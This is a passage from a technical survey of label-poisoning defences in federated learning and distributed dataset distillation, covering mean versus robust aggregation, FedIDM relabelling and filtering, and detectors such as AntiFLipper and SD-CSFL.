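| 3 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 8.9 | 2.5 |

The mean has the smaller bound whenever $A/\xi$ is below the number shown. At a ratio of 1, which is roughly what Peng and colleagues measured with one class per client, the mean has a smaller bound than any robust rule.

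A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, as the earlier example of ten clients shows. Seven careful clients sent values between 0.9 and 1.1 for one coordinate and three mislabellers sent −0.5, so $\xi=0.1$ and $A=1.5$. The mean's bound is $0.3\times1.5=0.45$, which equals its error. For a single coordinate, the trimmed mean has $\rho=2.25$ and a bound of 0.225, but its error was 0.0375.

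Now suppose the honest values are spread ten times as widely, at 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1.5 and 2. The trimmed mean's bound rises to 2.25, five times the mean's, but its actual error is 0.375, still below the mean's 0.45.

The plain mean becomes more accurate than the trimmed mean when the honest values are lopsided. If five honest clients send 0 and two send 3.5, the correct average is still 1. The trimmed mean drops both large values and returns 0, an error of 1.0. The plain mean returns 0.55, as before, an error of 0.45.

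Giving each client a single class produces this kind of lopsidedness. An untrained network with ten classes gives each a probability of 0.1. In the part of the gradient for the "cat" output, the only client with cats sends $-0.9h$, and each of the other nine sends $0.1h$ for its own images. The median is therefore close to the nine clients' values and mostly excludes the contribution from the only client whose data can teach the network to recognize cats.

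### What the experiments found

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression and a small two-layer network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using ten clients, one of them poisoned. They divided the data at random, by a Dirichlet split with parameter 1, or with one class per client. The poisoned client replaced each label $b$ with either $9-b$ or the label that was least likely under the current model. Besides the trimmed mean, centered clipping and FABA, they tested LFighter, a defence against label flipping that groups similar gradients and discards the suspect group.

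With one class per client, the mean was the most accurate aggregation rule for all three models, although every rule was less accurate than training without an attack. For softmax regression, the mean was clearly the worst rule when the data was divided randomly, and FABA and LFighter did best on the Dirichlet split.

The test with one class per client favours the mean in one respect, because the poisoned client holds the only training images of its class. Even a server that excluded the right client would have no correct examples from which to learn that class. The mean does better there mainly because it keeps the honest clients' contributions, so the result gives little evidence of how well it resists wrong labels when correct examples exist.

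A more detailed experiment varied both the Dirichlet parameter and the share of labels that the poisoned client flipped. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent, for the two-layer network on MNIST. "None" means that all labels were correct.

| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 94.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
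| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.03 | None | 94.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

The mean was the best rule in 21 of the 36 combinations tested, including all six with the parameter set to 0.01. It beat the trimmed mean in all 36. But at 0.1, a common setting in federated learning research, the mean came 11 points behind LFighter when the poisoned client flipped every label.

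Robust rules reduced performance even when no client mislabelled data. At 0.01, the trimmed mean scored more than 14 points below the mean, only because it discarded honest contributions. A server that uses the trimmed mean as a precaution takes this loss in every round, whether or not it has a bad client.

The results also suggest that the mean can tolerate some careless annotation. When the poisoned client flipped 60% of its labels, the mean lost at most one point compared with correct labels, at every level of unevenness. Most of its losses came when the client flipped 80% or more. These results cover only one bad client in ten on an easy dataset, and the flipping followed a fixed rule that human errors may not resemble.

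Yin and colleagues found much greater damage from the same change of labels, with a fall of 17 points when one client in ten was bad and the data were evenly divided. The two-layer network was hardly affected in the comparable case. The studies used different networks and training procedures, so the harm from using the mean may depend heavily on those choices.

Some newer robust rules offer alternatives to the mean and the median, and may cope better with uneven data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) proposes FedLAW, which learns how much weight to give each client. On an uneven split of CIFAR-100 with label flipping, its accuracy fell only from 42.3% with 10% bad clients to 37.5% with 40%. Several older robust rules deteriorated badly in these tests, and some ended near the 1% expected from guessing.

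### Networks without a server

Hospitals might also train together without a server. Each would update its own model, send it to its neighbours in the network, and combine the models it receives with its own. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to this case.

The error of a robust rule then depends on the neighbourhood with the largest fraction of poisoned participants. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of poisoned participants in the whole network and $\delta_{\max}$ the largest such fraction in any group made up of an honest participant and its neighbours. When the data is so uneven that $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size, the error is of order $\delta^2\xi^2$ for a weighted mean and $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$ for the best robust rule in a class that includes the trimmed mean and FABA. Rules in this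 class return the honest value whenever the honest inputs are identical and form a majority.

One tested network, a "fan", has nine honest participants in a chain and one poisoned participant linked to all of them. The poisoned participant makes up a tenth of the network but supplies a third of the data combined by a participant at the end of the chain. Ignoring constants, the robust rule's error under the formulas is about 11 times the weighted mean's. In a second network, made of two densely connected groups, the corresponding fractions are 1/10 and 1/9, and the errors differ by only about 23%.

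The weighted mean can also outperform robust rules if removing the poisoned participants would split the honest ones into separate groups, or if honest participants have few links to one another and many poisoned neighbours. In both cases the upper bound for robust rules may not apply. The weighted mean passes information through poisoned participants, which still hold useful models, whereas a robust rule may cut those connections.

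Peng and colleagues' 2026 experiments used softmax regression on MNIST and a larger neural network on CIFAR-100. When each participant held different classes, the weighted mean was the best rule in two of the three communication networks tested and among the best in the third, which had two groups. When the data was divided evenly, the weighted mean lost this advantage, and robust rules did better on the fan network. The new theory covers only training on full local datasets, but the CIFAR-100 experiments used random batches.

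### Attackers who choose their labels well, or change more than labels

The limited damage from label poisoning can still be serious. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who can read the model and the honest gradients before every step. The attacker works out which label flips would turn the average gradient farthest from its honest direction, and makes only those. This did far more harm than flipping the same number of labels at random. For a fixed number of flips, the attack could also do more harm when the attacker controlled more of the data, even though a smaller share of it was flipped.

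Although designed against the mean, the attack also harmed models trained with the median and trimmed mean. Against those rules it did almost as much damage as "Little is Enough", an established attack that sends forged gradients. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' bound, which limits the error but doesn't guarantee that it is small. The result also shows that fixed flipping rules such as $b\to9-b$ understate what a well-informed attacker can do. A hospital with poor labels has no such strategy, and to carry out this attack, a malicious client would need to see the other clients' gradients or estimate them from its own data.

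The mean loses its advantage once attackers can change more than labels. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, study clients that compute their gradients honestly on data they have corrupted in any way, including the inputs. For a class of loss functions that includes strongly convex ones, they prove that some error proportional to $\delta$ and to the unevenness of the data is unavoidable. The trimmed mean, combined with momentum (a running average of each client's gradients), limits the error to this level even when clients send arbitrary messages, provided the loss is not too much steeper in some directions than in others. The mean has no comparable guarantee, because extreme inputs can produce extreme gradients.

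Their analysis also distinguishes a few fully corrupted clients from a few bad examples at every client. When the errors are spread over all clients, their effect depends on the variation between examples within a client, not on the differences between clients. So when clients differ strongly, a few fully corrupted clients are a greater threat than the same fraction of corrupted data spread over all clients.

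A server can't check which kind of attacker it faces, because it has no proof that a client computed its gradient from genuine images. The server could cap the length of every gradient, which would restore a limit on $A$, but the cap would also shorten gradients from honest clients with unusual data.

### What carries over to joint distillation

All these results concern the error of a trained model, but part of the argument applies directly to gradient sharing. The mean of the clients' "cat" gradients differs from the honest mean by at most $\delta A$, where $\delta$ and $A$ are now measured for that class alone. When three of the five clients with cat data mislabel it, as in the DistDD example, $\delta$ is 0.6. The median then has no guarantee, but the mean's weak guarantee still holds.

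However, the conditions that favour the mean are probably less common in distributed dataset distillation. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, clients' data differed because the clients held different classes. Comparing gradients one class at a time, as DistDD does, removes most of that difference, which makes $\xi$ small and strengthens the case for a robust rule. The mean should have its advantage mainly when clients' examples of the same class differ, which none of these experiments tests.

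Training the network can tip the balance further. In the earlier example, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for real cats and 0.05 for mislabelled dogs. If all feature vectors have the same length $\|h\|$, an honest client's gradient at the cat output has length at most $0.1\|h\|$, so honest clients' gradients lie within $0.2\|h\|$ of their average. A client whose "cat" images are all dogs that look much alike sends a gradient of length about $0.95\|h\|$, at least $0.85\|h\|$ from that average. The ratio $A/\xi$ at this output is then at least 4.25, and it grows as the network improves. But an honest client with rare cats that the network mistakes for dogs would also send a long gradient, which raises $\xi$ again.

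Nobody has proved that a more accurate gradient leads to better synthetic images. A proof is difficult because the mismatch is generally not convex and the target changes between rounds, the same obstacles that limit DistDD's convergence proof. A bound on the error in one gradient does not guarantee anything about the accuracy of a new model trained on the finished set.

With set averaging, the same arithmetic limits how far poisoned clients can move the average pixel values. If the server enforces a fixed pixel range, the limit holds even for clients that return arbitrary images. Small pixel changes can still greatly affect a trained model, so the limit may offer little protection. The theorems don't apply to pooling, because it doesn't average matching vectors.

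## FedIDM: relabelling the pooled synthetic images and rejecting client updates

A server that pools distilled images can't take a median over them, but it receives finished, labelled images from known clients, which gradient sharing doesn't provide. FedIDM, by Yang and colleagues, uses these images in two stages. In the relabelling stage, clients upload distilled images, and the server corrects the labels and trains a shared model on the relabelled images. In the filtering stage, clients send ordinary model updates instead, and the server uses the corrected images to decide which updates to accept.

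### How the server corrects the labels

Clients distil their data by distribution matching. They add a term to the objective that rewards synthetic images when a network assigns them to their labelled class, which should make each image more typical of that class. In each round, the server pools the images from the last few rounds and makes two altered copies of each, for instance by cropping or flipping it.

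The server also trains a correction network with two outputs. For a synthetic image $s_i$, the output $r_i=f(s_i)$ is a list of features, and $h(s_i)$ gives a probability for each class. The centre of class $k$ is the average of all the images' features, weighted by the network's own predictions:

$$\mu_k=\frac{\sum_i h(s_i)_k\, r_i}{\sum_i h(s_i)_k}.$$

How well image $i$ fits class $k$ depends on its distance from that centre, compared with its distances from the others:

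$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\exp\left(-\|r_i-\mu_k\|^2/2\sigma_k\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\|r_i-\mu_j\|^2/2\sigma_j\right)},$$

where $\sigma_k$ measures the spread of class $k$. Suppose an image labelled "frog" has a squared distance of 0.4 from the cat centre, 1.6 from the frog centre and 2 from each of the other eight, and every $\sigma_k$ is 0.25. Its fit to "cat" is then 0.71 and its fit to "frog" only 0.06.

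The server collects every image's fit to its claimed label and fits a mixture of two bell curves to these values, much as the single-machine methods do with losses. Let $\beta_i$ be the probability that image $i$ belongs to the better-fitting group. The server blends the claimed label $y_i$ with the network's prediction:

$$\tilde y_i=\beta_i\,y_i+(1-\beta_i)\,h(s_i).$$

If $\beta_i$ is 0.1 for the image labelled "frog", and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "frog" 0.1, the blended label is 72% cat and 19% frog.

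The blended labels serve only to train the correction network, whose loss has three terms. The first pushes the prediction for each copy of an image towards the blended label of the other copy. The second, which uses no labels, pulls the features of the two copies together and pushes those of different images apart. The third trains the network on mixtures of two images, with their labels mixed in the same proportion.

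The trained network then predicts a label for every image in the pool. These predictions replace all the claimed labels, so even a label that the mixture rated as certainly correct can change. The server then trains the shared model on the relabelled pool.

Most of this procedure already appears in *Twin Contrastive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Huang, Zhang and Shan, 2023), a method for one machine. That method compares each image with the centre of a whole class rather than with its nearest neighbours, which may also be mislabelled when many labels are wrong. Its loss also includes a term that stops the network from putting every image in the same class. Yang and colleagues omit this term. The original method could learn from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, whereas a pool of synthetic images may hold only about a thousand.

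No client is excluded in this stage. The server repairs labels and keeps every image, whoever sent it.

However, relabelling cannot fully repair images that a client distilled from mislabelled originals. If half of a client's "cat" photographs are dogs, its synthetic cats may have features of both animals, so neither label would be right. Splitting the label between the two classes might limit the harm, but the image would still be a poor example of either. Yang and colleagues did not test this case, since their attackers distil correctly and then change the labels on the finished images.

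### How the server filters client updates

In the filtering stage, the server trains a copy of the shared model on the relabelled pool and uses the resulting change in the weights as the reference update. This is similar to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), except that the FLTrust server computes its reference update on a small, clean dataset it has collected itself, while FedIDM uses the clients' distilled images. FLTrust weights each client's update by its cosine similarity with the reference and ignores updates whose similarity is negative.

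In each round, the server

1. combines each client's update with recent global updates to obtain a corrected direction;
2. discards the update if the cosine similarity $\alpha_i$ between this direction and the reference is zero or less;
3. groups the remaining updates by $\alpha_i$, using the clustering algorithm DBSCAN, and keeps one at random from each group;
4. rescales these updates to the median length of the original updates that passed the cosine test;
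5. applies each one to the model separately, measures the loss on the pool and drops the $K$ updates with the highest loss;
6. averages the rest, weighted by $\alpha_i$.

The correction in the first step makes the cosine test more lenient than it sounds. Let $u_i$ be client $i$'s update, scaled to length 1, and let $m$ be a weighted average of recent global updates, each also scaled to length 1. Apart from a constant factor, Yang and colleagues' formula gives the corrected direction as

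$$u_i+\lambda m,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. If $v$ is the reference update scaled to length 1, the client passes when $u_i\cdot v>-\lambda\, m\cdot v$. With $\lambda=0.9$ and a similarity of 0.4 between $m$ and $v$, the client's own update can have a cosine similarity as low as −0.36 and still pass. FLTrust would ignore that update.

This leniency helps honest clients with unusual data, but it also lets through updates that have little to do with the task. In a network with millions of weights, the cosine similarity between a random direction and the reference is very close to zero, so random noise would pass. The later steps therefore have to do much of the filtering.

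Grouping weakens attackers who send identical updates. If 25 attackers submit the same vector, they all have the same $\alpha_i$ and fall into one group, from which the server keeps one update at random. The protection is weaker if an attacker varies its updates enough to spread them over several groups, or if the attackers' $\alpha_i$ is close to that of honest clients. If a group contains 25 attackers and five honest clients, the server has a five-in-six chance of keeping an attacker's update.

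### Results with half the clients malicious

Yang and colleagues tested FedIDM on three image collections: CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes merged into 20 broader ones; and Tiny-20, a set of 20 randomly chosen classes from Tiny-ImageNet. They split the data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The CIFAR-10 tests used 250 clients, 50 of which took part in each round. The other tests used 50 clients, all of which took part in every round. Training lasted 1,000 rounds, and in a randomly chosen half of these, the attacker controlled half of the participating clients.

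The attacker changed the labels of distilled images during the relabelling stage and used one of three attacks on the updates during the filtering stage. "Little is Enough" (LIE) shifts each coordinate of the honest average by a small amount. STAT-OPT pushes against the honest average as far as it can without the aggregation rule rejecting the update. DYN-OPT does the same in a direction that depends on the data. The table gives the final model's test error in per cent.

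| Dataset | Attack | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | FedIDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LIE | 82.0 | 88.7 | 36.9 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | STAT-OPT | 90.0 | 74.4 | 34.0 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | DYN-OPT | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.2 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LIE | 87.9 | 93.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | STAT-OPT | 95.0 | 86.0 | 39.8 | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | DYN-OPT | 95.0 | 95.0 | 39.5 | 16.4 |
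| Tiny-20 | LIE | 89.1 | 94.5 | 46.8 | 27.4 |
| Tiny-20 | STAT-OPT | 95.0 | 83.0 | 49.4 | 28.0 |
| Tiny-20 | DYN-OPT | 95.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 27.5 |

Random guessing gives an error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on the other two, so several attacks reduced the model to guessing under plain averaging and the trimmed mean. This is unsurprising for the trimmed mean, which has no guarantee once half of the clients are bad. FLTrust is the more informative comparison because it doesn't need an honest majority.

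FLTrust did far better in its own evaluation. Cao and colleagues report that with 40% to 60% malicious clients and fewer than 100 clean examples, it matched the accuracy that plain averaging reaches without an attack. They also found that the clean examples must not differ too much from the clients' data. Yang and colleagues attribute FLTrust's high error in their tests to such a difference. FedIDM's lead therefore depends partly on the clean dataset they gave FLTrust, and better data might narrow it. Still, FedIDM avoids the problem that FLTrust has when a server can't obtain representative data.

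The comparison may also favour FedIDM in the early rounds, because during the relabelling stage its attackers could only change labels. Clients in the other systems send model updates from the start and can forge them in every attacked round. Yang and colleagues did not test attackers who upload arbitrary images, such as noise or pictures with a hidden trigger.

FedIDM was tested on CIFAR-10 with each stage switched off in turn. Without label correction, it failed against both flipped labels and DYN-OPT. With label correction but plain averaging of the updates, it still failed against DYN-OPT. Filtering therefore depends on the relabelling. If the pool contains many wrong labels, the reference update points in the wrong direction, and the loss on the pool no longer separates good updates from bad ones.

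### How many labels the server gets right

An audit of the relabelled pool gives the most direct evidence about distilled data. Yang and colleagues used two attacks described in *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). The static attack changes label $y$ to $9-y$ on CIFAR-10, which in the dataset's usual class order swaps cats with frogs and dogs with deer. The dynamic attack gives each image the label with the lowest probability under the attacker's own model.

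| Dataset | Attack | Flipped labels corrected | Correct labels spoiled | Wrong labels left per 1,000 images, if half were flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Static | 71.2% | 0.3% | 146 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dynamic | 84.1% | 0.7% | 83 |
| CIFAR-100 | Static | 76.3% | 3.7% | 137 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dynamic | 97.1% | 0.4% | 17 |
| Tiny-20 | Static | 75.7% | 3.7% | 140 |
| Tiny-20 | Dynamic | 92.7% | 1.6% | 44 |

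The last column is calculated from the audit's rates. Xiong and colleagues give an example in which ten clients would upload 900 images, with ten images per class. In a slightly larger pool of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images where the static attack flips 500 labels, the server corrects 356, leaves 144 wrong and mislabels one or two of the 500 images whose labels were correct. The share of wrong labels falls from 50% to about 15%. With 100 images of each class, about 14 of the images finally labelled "cat" would be frogs.

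The dynamic attack was easier to correct on all three datasets, probably because it assigns labels that don't resemble the image, and a network can easily distinguish a cat from a truck. The static attack always gives the same wrong label to images of one class, which forms a consistent pattern like the asymmetric noise in the single-machine experiments.

The audited rates of 71% and 0.3% are possible under the static attack only if correct labels have some advantage. If half of all labels were flipped in every round, nothing in the pool would show which were right, as in the earlier case of half-swapped cats and dogs, and the server would, on average, spoil correct labels as often as it corrected wrong ones.

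That advantage probably comes from the rounds without an attack. If half the clients flip labels in half the rounds, about 25% of the labels in a pool that covers many rounds are wrong. At the audited rates, about 74 of 1,000 labels would remain wrong. An attacker could remove the advantage by flipping labels in every round, but Yang and colleagues always left half the rounds free of attacks. They report that FedIDM remained robust when they varied the share of malicious clients.

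Relabelling can also add more errors than it removes when few labels are wrong. In the static attack on CIFAR-100, it removes 76.3% of wrong labels and spoils 3.7% of correct ones. At those rates, it increases the number of errors if fewer than about 4.6% of the labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is only 0.4%. Both thresholds may be overestimates, because the network would probably spoil fewer labels in a cleaner pool. An audit of a pool with no flipped labels would show how many errors relabelling adds when all clients are honest.

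The low average can hide a high error rate among rare examples. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show an unusual kind of cat, and the correction network mislabels all 20 as another animal. This would spoil only 2% of the pool's labels, less than the 3.7% in two of the audits, but it would leave the pool with no correctly labelled example of that kind. Yang and colleagues do not report the spoiled labels by class or client.

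### What filtering can cost honest clients

The filters can discard many honest updates even if nobody attacks. Suppose all 50 clients in a round are honest and pass the cosine test. If their $\alpha_i$ values form 15 groups, the server keeps 15 updates and discards 35. With $K=5$, it then drops five more and trains on the remaining ten.

The groups could be much larger than this. DBSCAN joins two updates if their $\alpha_i$ values are closer than a chosen distance, and extends a group through chains of such neighbours. If fifty values lie between 0.2 and 0.5, neighbouring values are on average about 0.006 apart. Unless the chosen distance is tiny, most of these clients end up in one group, and the server keeps a single update from it.

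Yang and colleagues justify the grouping by saying that updates with similar contributions may have similar effects. But $\alpha_i$ is a single number, and two updates can be equally similar to the reference while differing in every other respect. If two updates each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the reference and share nothing else, their cosine similarity with each other is only 0.09. Two such updates might come from a hospital with many cancer cases and a children's clinic.

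The choice within a group is random, so a client left out in one round may contribute in the next. The grouping can favour unusual clients, because a client whose $\alpha_i$ is far from everyone else's is in a group of its own and always passes this step, while only one member of a large group does.

The loss filter also works against these unusual clients, and does so more consistently. A client with few classes tends to send an update that improves the model on those classes and makes it worse on others. Since the pool covers all the classes, that client's updates are likely to have a high loss in every round. The server rejects updates one round at a time, but it could end up excluding the client permanently.

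An earlier relabelling mistake can add to this. If the correction network has mislabelled a client's images of rare cats, an update that teaches the model to recognise those cats correctly increases the loss on those images. The server would then count that increase as evidence against the client.

Yang and colleagues describe the loss filter in two ways, and the choice between them also affects how often it rejects honest clients. In the text, the server drops the $K$ updates with the highest loss, even when all updates are good. In the formula, the server keeps every update whose loss is below a fixed limit, so it might remove none. The formula would be safer for honest clients, provided the server could choose a suitable limit and adjust it as the model improves.

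Yang and colleagues report neither the share of honest updates that the filters reject nor the model's error without an attack. They also give no value for $K$, the number of images per class or the length of the relabelling stage. Without these figures, we can't calculate how much the filtering harms honest clients. FedIDM's error on CIFAR-10 was almost the same under all three attacks, between 13.8% and 14.1%, so much of it probably has other causes, which could include discarded honest work, uneven data and the limits of the network. FedIDM also became less accurate as the Dirichlet parameter fell from 0.5 to 0.1, but plain averaging does too.

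FedIDM's overhead matters more if attacks are rare. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that in systems with thousands of devices, attackers could realistically poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients and directly manipulate the updates of at most 0.01%. In a consortium of ten hospitals, one bad member is already 10%. Even there, it is extreme to assume that half the members are malicious, and the protection would add overhead in every round. Careless labelling may be much more common than attacks, but the FedIDM paper reports no test with carelessly labelled original images.

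### Other imperfect yardsticks

A server can also obtain a distilled dataset for judging updates without asking clients for images. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, propose SafeFL, in which the server saves the shared model after each of the first 25 to 30 rounds. It then distils 100 synthetic examples from these saved models by trajectory matching. From then on, it computes each client model's loss on these examples. The SafeFL-ML version rejects clients whose loss is above the median, while the SafeFL-CL version groups the losses and keeps the clients in the largest group.

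Unlike Yang and colleagues, Dou and colleagues tested their method on a group without attackers. On CIFAR-10, SafeFL-CL classified all the honest clients correctly, compared with 82% for FLTrust. The results for SafeFL-ML raise doubts about the data, however. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed cut-off flags half of the clients in every round, so it should misjudge about half of them when there are no attackers, yet their table gives its accuracy as 94%.

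A server can also evaluate clients without any dataset. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, add up all the clients' models and exclude each client whose cosine similarity with the sum falls below a threshold. The sum includes malicious clients' models, so it becomes a less reliable reference as the number of malicious clients grows. Lesaignoux and colleagues assume that at most half of the clients are malicious.

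The data a server uses to judge updates can be useful even when it is imperfect. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on CIFAR-10 but gave the server 900 images from a different collection, which contained no frogs, one of the CIFAR-10 classes. The server used these images both to filter updates and to train the model a little further after each round. This greatly improved accuracy under a mixture of label flipping and reversed updates, in some cases even when more than half the clients were malicious. Mai and colleagues recommend a loose cosine threshold, such as zero, because a strict one removes honest contributions. They also note that a server rarely knows what fraction of updates to drop.

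Given these results, FedIDM can plausibly tolerate the wrong labels that remain in its pool. These errors could do more harm later in training, because mislabelled images gain influence as the model becomes more accurate. However, the reference update uses all classes together, so correctly labelled frogs partly cancel the effect of frogs labelled "cat". Yang and colleagues' curves are stable, so the effect was too small to destabilise training in their experiments.

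### Rejected clients leave their images behind

When the filtering stage rejects a client, the images that client uploaded earlier stay in the pool, some of them still with the wrong label. They continue to influence the reference update and the loss filter, so they affect which updates the server accepts, even if it rejects every update from that client.

The server knows who sent each image, so it could use the relabelling stage to find such clients sooner. Suppose a client uploads 90 CIFAR-10 images and flips every label by the static rule. At the audited rates, the server would correct about 64 of them. For an honest client with 90 correct labels, it would change less than one label on average. Counting the relabelled images from each client would separate the two, and the server could then delete the attacker's images or ask the client to check its labels. FedIDM does not keep such a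 count. Deleting images automatically would be risky, because an honest client with rare examples might also have a high count.

FedIDM's end product is a model, which also limits what its results show about joint distillation. Yang and colleagues measure that model's error after many rounds of federated training on the clients' original data. They do not train a new model on the relabelled pool alone, which would be the natural test of a distilled dataset. The low test errors therefore show that the pool is good enough to start the training and judge updates, but not that someone who received only the pool could train an accurate model from it.

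## Finding clients with bad labels in federated model training: exclusion, repair and false alarms

Researchers built the detectors in this section for federated training of a shared model, not for joint distillation. But a server that collects gradients for distillation receives similar signals, and it could also ask clients how well the network predicts their labels. In a system like DistDD, these signals arrive already split by class. Two of the four detectors below exclude suspect clients and two repair their labels.

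### AntiFLipper: the accuracy a client should report

If a client's labels are wrong, the shared model will seem inaccurate on its data. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, turn this into a test. In each round, every client runs the current model on its own examples and reports, for each class, how many examples it holds and how many the model classified correctly. The server pools these reports, giving trusted clients more weight, to estimate the model's accuracy $\hat A_k$ on each class $k$. It then computes a residual for each client $j$:

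$$r_j = a_j-\sum_k \pi_{jk}\,\hat A_k,$$

where $a_j$ is the client's overall accuracy and $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of its examples with label $k$.

The sum is the accuracy expected for the client's mix of classes. Suppose the model classifies 90% of trucks correctly but only 50% of cats. A client with 80% cats and 20% trucks should then report 58%, and if it does, its residual is zero, even if most other clients report 75%. If the client has swapped the two labels, it reports 80% trucks and 20% cats, so the expected accuracy rises to 82%. The model's predictions almost never match the swapped labels, so the measured accuracy is close to zero and the residual is close to −0.82.

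This correction matters a great deal when the data is uneven. Rahman and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. When the server compared raw accuracies, it excluded 18.3 of the 20 clients on average, and the model reached only 16.3% accuracy. When it used the residual instead, it excluded none, and the model reached 54.3%.

Clients can also lie about their accuracy, so the server checks their updates. It compares the direction of each client's last-layer update with the coordinate-wise median of all the last-layer updates, and marks any update whose similarity to the median is unusually low. A client gets a flag in each round when the server marks its update or its trust score is below 5% of an equal share. After six flags, the server permanently excludes the client, but it never excludes more than 40% of the clients.

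In the main test, CIFAR-10 data was split among 20 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, and eight of the clients swapped labels in pairs, such as bird with cat and deer with dog. Multi-Krum averages the several updates that Krum ranks best, and FLAME groups similar updates and rejects the rest.

| Method | Accuracy | Bad clients found | Honest clients excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 44.2% | – | – |
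| Coordinate-wise median | 57.9% | – | – |
| FLAME | 56.9% | 42% | 17% |
| LFighter | 59.0% | 46% | 8% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.8% | 75% | 33% |
| FLTrust | 69.2% | 92% | 44% |
| AntiFLipper | 72.0% | 100% | 0% |

The 40% limit helps explain the zero in the last row. It allows only eight exclusions, and there are eight bad clients, so once the server has found them all, it can't exclude an honest one. Tests with fewer bad clients are a better measure of false alarms. With 10% to 30% of clients flipping labels, AntiFLipper still found all of them but excluded up to 14% of the honest ones, or one or two clients in some runs.

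The flags never expire, so longer training could produce more false positives. In the run with 20 honest clients and very uneven data, the update check flagged 0.6% of client updates, or about 0.6 flags per client over 100 rounds. At that rate, the average honest client would collect six flags over 1,000 rounds and qualify for exclusion.

The residual corrects for how many examples of each class a client holds, but not for what they look like. Rahman and colleagues assume that the model's error rates on a class are the same at every client. If one client's cats are hairless and the model recognises 10% of them, compared with 50% of cats elsewhere, that client's residual is as negative as that of a client with many wrong labels. These tests included no such client, because all their uneven splits were Dirichlet splits, which vary only the number of examples of each class.

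The correction can also help dishonest clients avoid detection. When the bad clients reported their accuracy on the original, correct labels, AntiFLipper found all of them at a Dirichlet parameter of 1, but only one of 24 over three runs at 0.1. At 0.1, a few clients hold most of each class, and if those clients are the bad ones, the expected accuracy comes largely from their own reports. A hospital with a careless annotator has no reason to fake its report, and when reports were honest, AntiFLipper found 23 of 24 bad clients with the same uneven data.

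### SD-CSFL: a bound on false positives

Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, in *SD-CSFL*, need no reports from clients. Their server makes its own test images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For CIFAR-10 it uses 14,523 pictures in exaggerated artistic styles. It runs each client's model on them and computes the average entropy of the predictions,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. Entropy is low when a model is confident and high when it is undecided.

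The server ranks the clients by entropy and rejects the lowest and highest fraction $\delta/2$ of them for that round. Alharbi and colleagues call $\delta$ the false-positive budget and set it to 0.60 in their main experiments, so the server accepts only the middle 40% of clients. They used 30 clients, and the table gives their results on CIFAR-10 when 12 of them were malicious.

| $\delta$ | Honest clients rejected, Dirichlet 0.9 | Malicious clients rejected, Dirichlet 0.9 | Honest clients rejected, Dirichlet 0.5 | Malicious clients rejected, Dirichlet 0.5 |
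|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% | 75% | 11% | 56% |
| 0.60 | 17% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 27% | 100% | 31% | 100% |

The false-positive rates at 0.60 don't fit the rule, under which the server should reject 18 of the 30 clients in every round. Even if those 18 include all 12 malicious clients, the other six are honest, so the false-positive rate should be at least 33% (6 of 18 honest clients), not 17% or 20%. If no clients are malicious, the server still rejects 18 of the 30.

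According to Alharbi and colleagues, the share of honest clients rejected in a round cannot exceed $\delta$. Their argument uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds from the ranks of scores. The method doesn't assume the scores follow a particular distribution, but it does assume that honest clients are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. Each honest client then has the same chance, about $\delta$, of having one of the extreme scores.

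An honest client with rare data is not exchangeable with the others. With 30 honest clients and a much stricter budget of $\delta=0.1$, the server rejects about three per round. If the clients are exchangeable, each is rejected in about ten of 100 rounds. If three of them hold unusual data and always have the most extreme scores, those three are rejected in all 100 rounds and the other 27 are never rejected. The average rejection rate is 10% in both cases, so the bound holds even when the joint model learns nothing from three honest clients.

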